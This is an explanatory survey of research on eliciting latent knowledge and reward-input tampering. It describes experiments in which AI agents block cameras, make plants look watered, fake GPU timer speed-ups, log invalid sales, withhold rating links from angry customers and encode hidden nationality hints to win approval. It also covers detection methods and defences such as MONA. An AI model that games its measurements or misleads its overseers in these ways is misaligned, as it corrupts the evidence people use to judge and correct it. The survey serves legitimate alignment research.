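Reading a trained model's beliefs has become a research problem in its own right. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in "Eliciting latent knowledge" (2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the set-up, as summarised in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report what it knows, which a belief-based reward function also needs it to do.

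The natural approach is to ask the model questions that people can check and to reward correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the concern that this could produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, but differ when the person is fooled, for instance by a picture over the lens. Cohen's agent faced a similar ambiguity between the number on the screen and the number the camera picks up.

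In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward, Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into theorems about causal influence diagrams. They define an honest answer as the most probable value under the agent's own model. Their results concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose optimally even when conditions change.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator (Theorem 5.1).
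- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce a simulator instead of an honest agent (Theorem 5.2).

Theorem 5.2 establishes only a possibility, and it applies only to training methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents. A method that examines the agent's internal workings, or favours honest agents for some other reason, could fall outside it. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out de Blanc's problem, and they offer no solution.

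Several groups are trying to look inside the model. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, and aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay there from predictions that it will only appear to. Other researchers train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes in the middle layers often found knowledge that did not depend on the model's final answer. But a probe can also pick up a mere correlation. *MechELK* (2026) adds a step that checks whether a feature causally contributes to the knowledge a model expresses, and reports 34 per cent fewer false positives than direct probing.

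*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead gives the model information during training about how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, and then prompts it at deployment to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating in the intended way.

The most encouraging result comes from simply asking a model how probable it thinks a claim is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability can stand in for it. For the best models, the stated probability retains over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses, but for weak models it retains much less. However, a model whose responses all reflected what a human would believe could also score well,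 because the test compares the stated probability with the model's other responses and not with the facts. If the stated probability became the reward, training would also favour whatever made the model state a high number, whether or not there was a diamond.

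## What experiments have shown

### The 2016 toy model

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early simulation of tampering and of one possible remedy. The agent can combine any of five world conditions with any of four "delusions", which makes 20 states. A judge assigns a true reward between −3 and 3, and the delusion determines what reward the agent receives. One delusion passes the true reward on unchanged, one reverses its sign, one always gives −3 and one always gives 3. The agent makes a single choice and can go straight to any state.

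The reward maximiser always chose a state with the delusion that pays 3. Ring and Orseau's argument about their reward-seeking agent predicts exactly this.

The other agent treats reward as evidence about which of ten candidate goals is the right one. This alone does not stop it from tampering, as a chess example in the paper shows. In it, an agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it should avoid losing and a one-third chance that it should lose. It can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Only the goal of losing gives a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent will conclude that it was right to lose. This plan is worth 1 to the agent, while a neutral position is worth 0.

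Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions for which

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. B is the probability that the agent will receive r in that state, delusions included. C is the probability that its true goal assigns r to that state. In the chess example, jamming the sensor makes B equal to 1 for a reward of 1, while C is only one third, so the rule forbids it. Under this rule, the agent cannot expect the evidence to shift its beliefs about its goal on average, just as an honest look did not shift the average belief about the diamond. In most versions of the simulation, only undeluded states satisfied the rule.

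The rule requires the designer to identify a few states that are certain to be free of delusion so that the agent can work out C. Two well-chosen states were enough in this simulation. The program calculates the best choice under each definition rather than learning by trial and error. The delusion overwrites the finished reward, so the agent is tampering with the reward function's output, not its input.

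### Blocking the camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied multi-step tampering on a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it registers a block going into the hole, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one block. But the agent can first push a block into the camera's line of sight, which lets the episode continue until it has delivered both blocks. The second block adds 1 to the total reward, while the step penalty is at most 0.5 over a full 50-step episode, so blocking the camera increases the total whenever the agent has time to deliver both blocks.

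Farquhar and colleagues describe blocking the camera as interfering with sensors that the reward function depends on. This fits the definition of input tampering a little loosely, because the agent delivers every block it is rewarded for. Blocking the camera corrupts only the input to the rule that ends the episode. It is input tampering if that rule counts as part of a reward function that should reward the agent for only one block.

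MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts future rewards. Under MONA, moving a block in front of the camera earns nothing unless the overseer approves of the move. In the causal influence diagram, no later reward counts towards the objective for the present action, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

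When the agent optimised one step at a time with accurate approval scores, it delivered one block and stopped. When it optimised over a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. With noisy approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, it performed well without tampering at some horizon.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for the version with neural networks and adds a test with less ideal approval:

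| Training | Tampers | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, not from new training runs. They confirm the original result but don't show that a new run would reproduce it.

The experiment in the third row addresses a weakness in the original design, whose ideal approval scores come from a policy that already performs the task. A history-based reward function that checks every move against a known solution has the same drawback. Heath replaced those approval scores with two classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of tampering, and used the difference as the reward. The best agent never tampered, but it rarely did the task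 either. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to tamper. It remains unclear whether MONA works with the kind of approval a real overseer could give.

Approval that depends on outcomes can restore the incentive that MONA removes. In another MONA task, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen model went on to make, instead of on a judgement of the rewritten text, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the text's tone.

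The same researchers also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model got less measured reward but wrote better code. This is a borderline case of input tampering because the designers asked the model to write the tests. They expected its choices to affect how test results relate to code quality, but they did not intend the results to become almost meaningless.

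### Watering tomatoes

DeepMind's suite of gridworlds includes one in which the agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. The environment records an observed reward, based on how the plants look, and a hidden reward, based on how many the agent has really watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grid to text and ran four language models on it for 100 episodes each, with at most 50 steps per episode.

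| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward, which is consistent with using the bucket. This gap does not show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because the prompts contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, without any mention of tomatoes that needed water or any explanation of what earned reward. GPT-5-mini also got only about a quarter of the available observed reward, far less than if it had fully exploited the bucket. A model that used the bucket occasionally while working out what to do could produce a similar gap.

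Qwen3-235B-Instruct's equal scores are no better evidence of good intentions. On a grid that tests whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao argue that missing instructions are not the main cause of the gaps between observed and hidden reward. They tested this on a boat-racing grid, where telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. But the exploit in that grid is to go back and forth over one rewarding tile while observations stay accurate, so the result provides little evidence about the bucket. Their reinforcement learning experiments used four other grids. In two of these, the reward did not match the intended task, and the models learned during training to exploit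 the mismatch before they found the intended solution. Whether training would make a model use the bucket more is unknown.

### Misleading the timer

Clearer cases of false input come from language models that write fast code for graphics processors. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with execution speed as the reward, which they call a "uniquely clear reward signal". Speed is hard to fault as a definition of the task, but the model found a way to distort the timer that measured it. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams, and the model learned to create extra streams that made the timing wrong. The timer showed an 18-fold speed-up when the computation was no faster than before.

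This fits the definition of input tampering. The reward function's input is a timer reading, which is meant to measure how long the computation takes. The model's program changed how the reading relates to the actual time, without changing the reward function. Extra streams can also be a legitimate way to make code faster, but using them counts as tampering here because of their effect on the reading.

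The case bears on the dispute between Cohen and Turner because training itself produced the behaviour. During training, the CUDA-L1 model sees earlier programs with their scores and must analyse why some scored better before writing a new one. It therefore has to use the score as evidence of what to aim for, much as Cohen expects a versatile agent to do. But the false speed-up also fits Turner's account, because training would reinforce a habit of adding streams whether or not the model represented the timer.

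MONA's short horizon would not remove this incentive, because the model writes the program and receives the reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent single-step exploits.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on NVIDIA's benchmark of graphics-processor problems and flagged 14.5 per cent of its submissions for exploits of all kinds. The program overrode the timing functions in 134 submissions (3.3 per cent) and hid work from the timer in 100 (2.5 per cent). If no submission did both, these two timing exploits account for about two fifths of the flagged submissions. The timing determined a benchmark score that the agent was trying to improve, not a reward for training it.

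Lin and colleagues used what they learned to build defences into the benchmark, such as running each program in an isolated process and scanning the code for common exploits. As with the car's GPS bug, these defences work only against exploits the designers have found.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of exploit that appeared during reinforcement learning on similar tasks, none of which involves the timer. For example, the model's code might call the existing operation it was supposed to replace, or define a new one and never use it. These programs evade the requirement to write a working replacement, but the timer can still measure them correctly, so they game the reward without tampering with its input.

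Input tampering can also happen outside coding tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, a model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. It can reach the quota by logging invalid ones, such as a sale that belongs to someone else, because the tool still counts them. In another, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating its work, but it can leave the link out when a customer is angry. Both exploits fit the definition of input tampering, because the first puts false entries in the sales record and the second makes the ratings unrepresentative of the customers.

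The sales setting had one of the three highest average exploit rates in the suite. When allowed more reasoning, Claude models exploited this setting less, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited it more. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average exploit rate across all eight settings by 32 to 170 per cent in four pairs of open-weight models. That average includes settings that don't involve falsifying a measurement, so it is only indirect evidence about tampering. Explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a setting substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

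### Telling real success from fake

None of the agents above was rewarded according to the beliefs of a world model it had learned. However, some experiments examine telling real successes from fake ones, a step that belief-based reward depends on.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They constructed the discrepancies between measurements and facts themselves instead of training an agent to tamper. In one dataset, each example is a short Python program about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" change the vault, and three measurements then report the greatest shine of any object in it, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still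 indicate one because an equally hard rock remains and the protector has already replaced the code behind the other two measurements.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of fake successes. They had trustworthy labels only for simple examples without tampering. Incomplete tampering makes the measurements disagree, so one technique trains a probe to recognise these cases, in the hope that it will also detect complete tampering, where all the measurements agree.

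The results varied by dataset. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On stories about an AI that had to meet a profit target and might deceive its auditors instead, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was still far from perfect. A classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the information was available but hard to find without those answers. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, the simple baselines beat the new techniques.

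More recently, in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models direct evidence about whether a reward report was accurate. The experiment used a game in which one of two options pays a point and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports reverse after round 4, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, so watching for longer does not help. The experiment therefore added a verified record of what one later round actually paid. Under the rules of the game, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so comparing this record with the report for that round shows which explanation is correct.

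Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time when nothing in the game had changed. It made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer outright, so it could understand the question. Its accuracy also depended on which round the record covered, though this was irrelevant. In the original set of games, it cleared the honest scorekeeper 84 per cent of the time if the record covered round 5, but only 40 per cent of the time if it covered round 6.

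A reward function that relied on judgements like these would often reject accurate evidence of success. However, the models were from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do better. The tested models were also judging someone else's reports and gained nothing from either answer, whereas the verdict of an agent under belief-based reward would affect its own reward.
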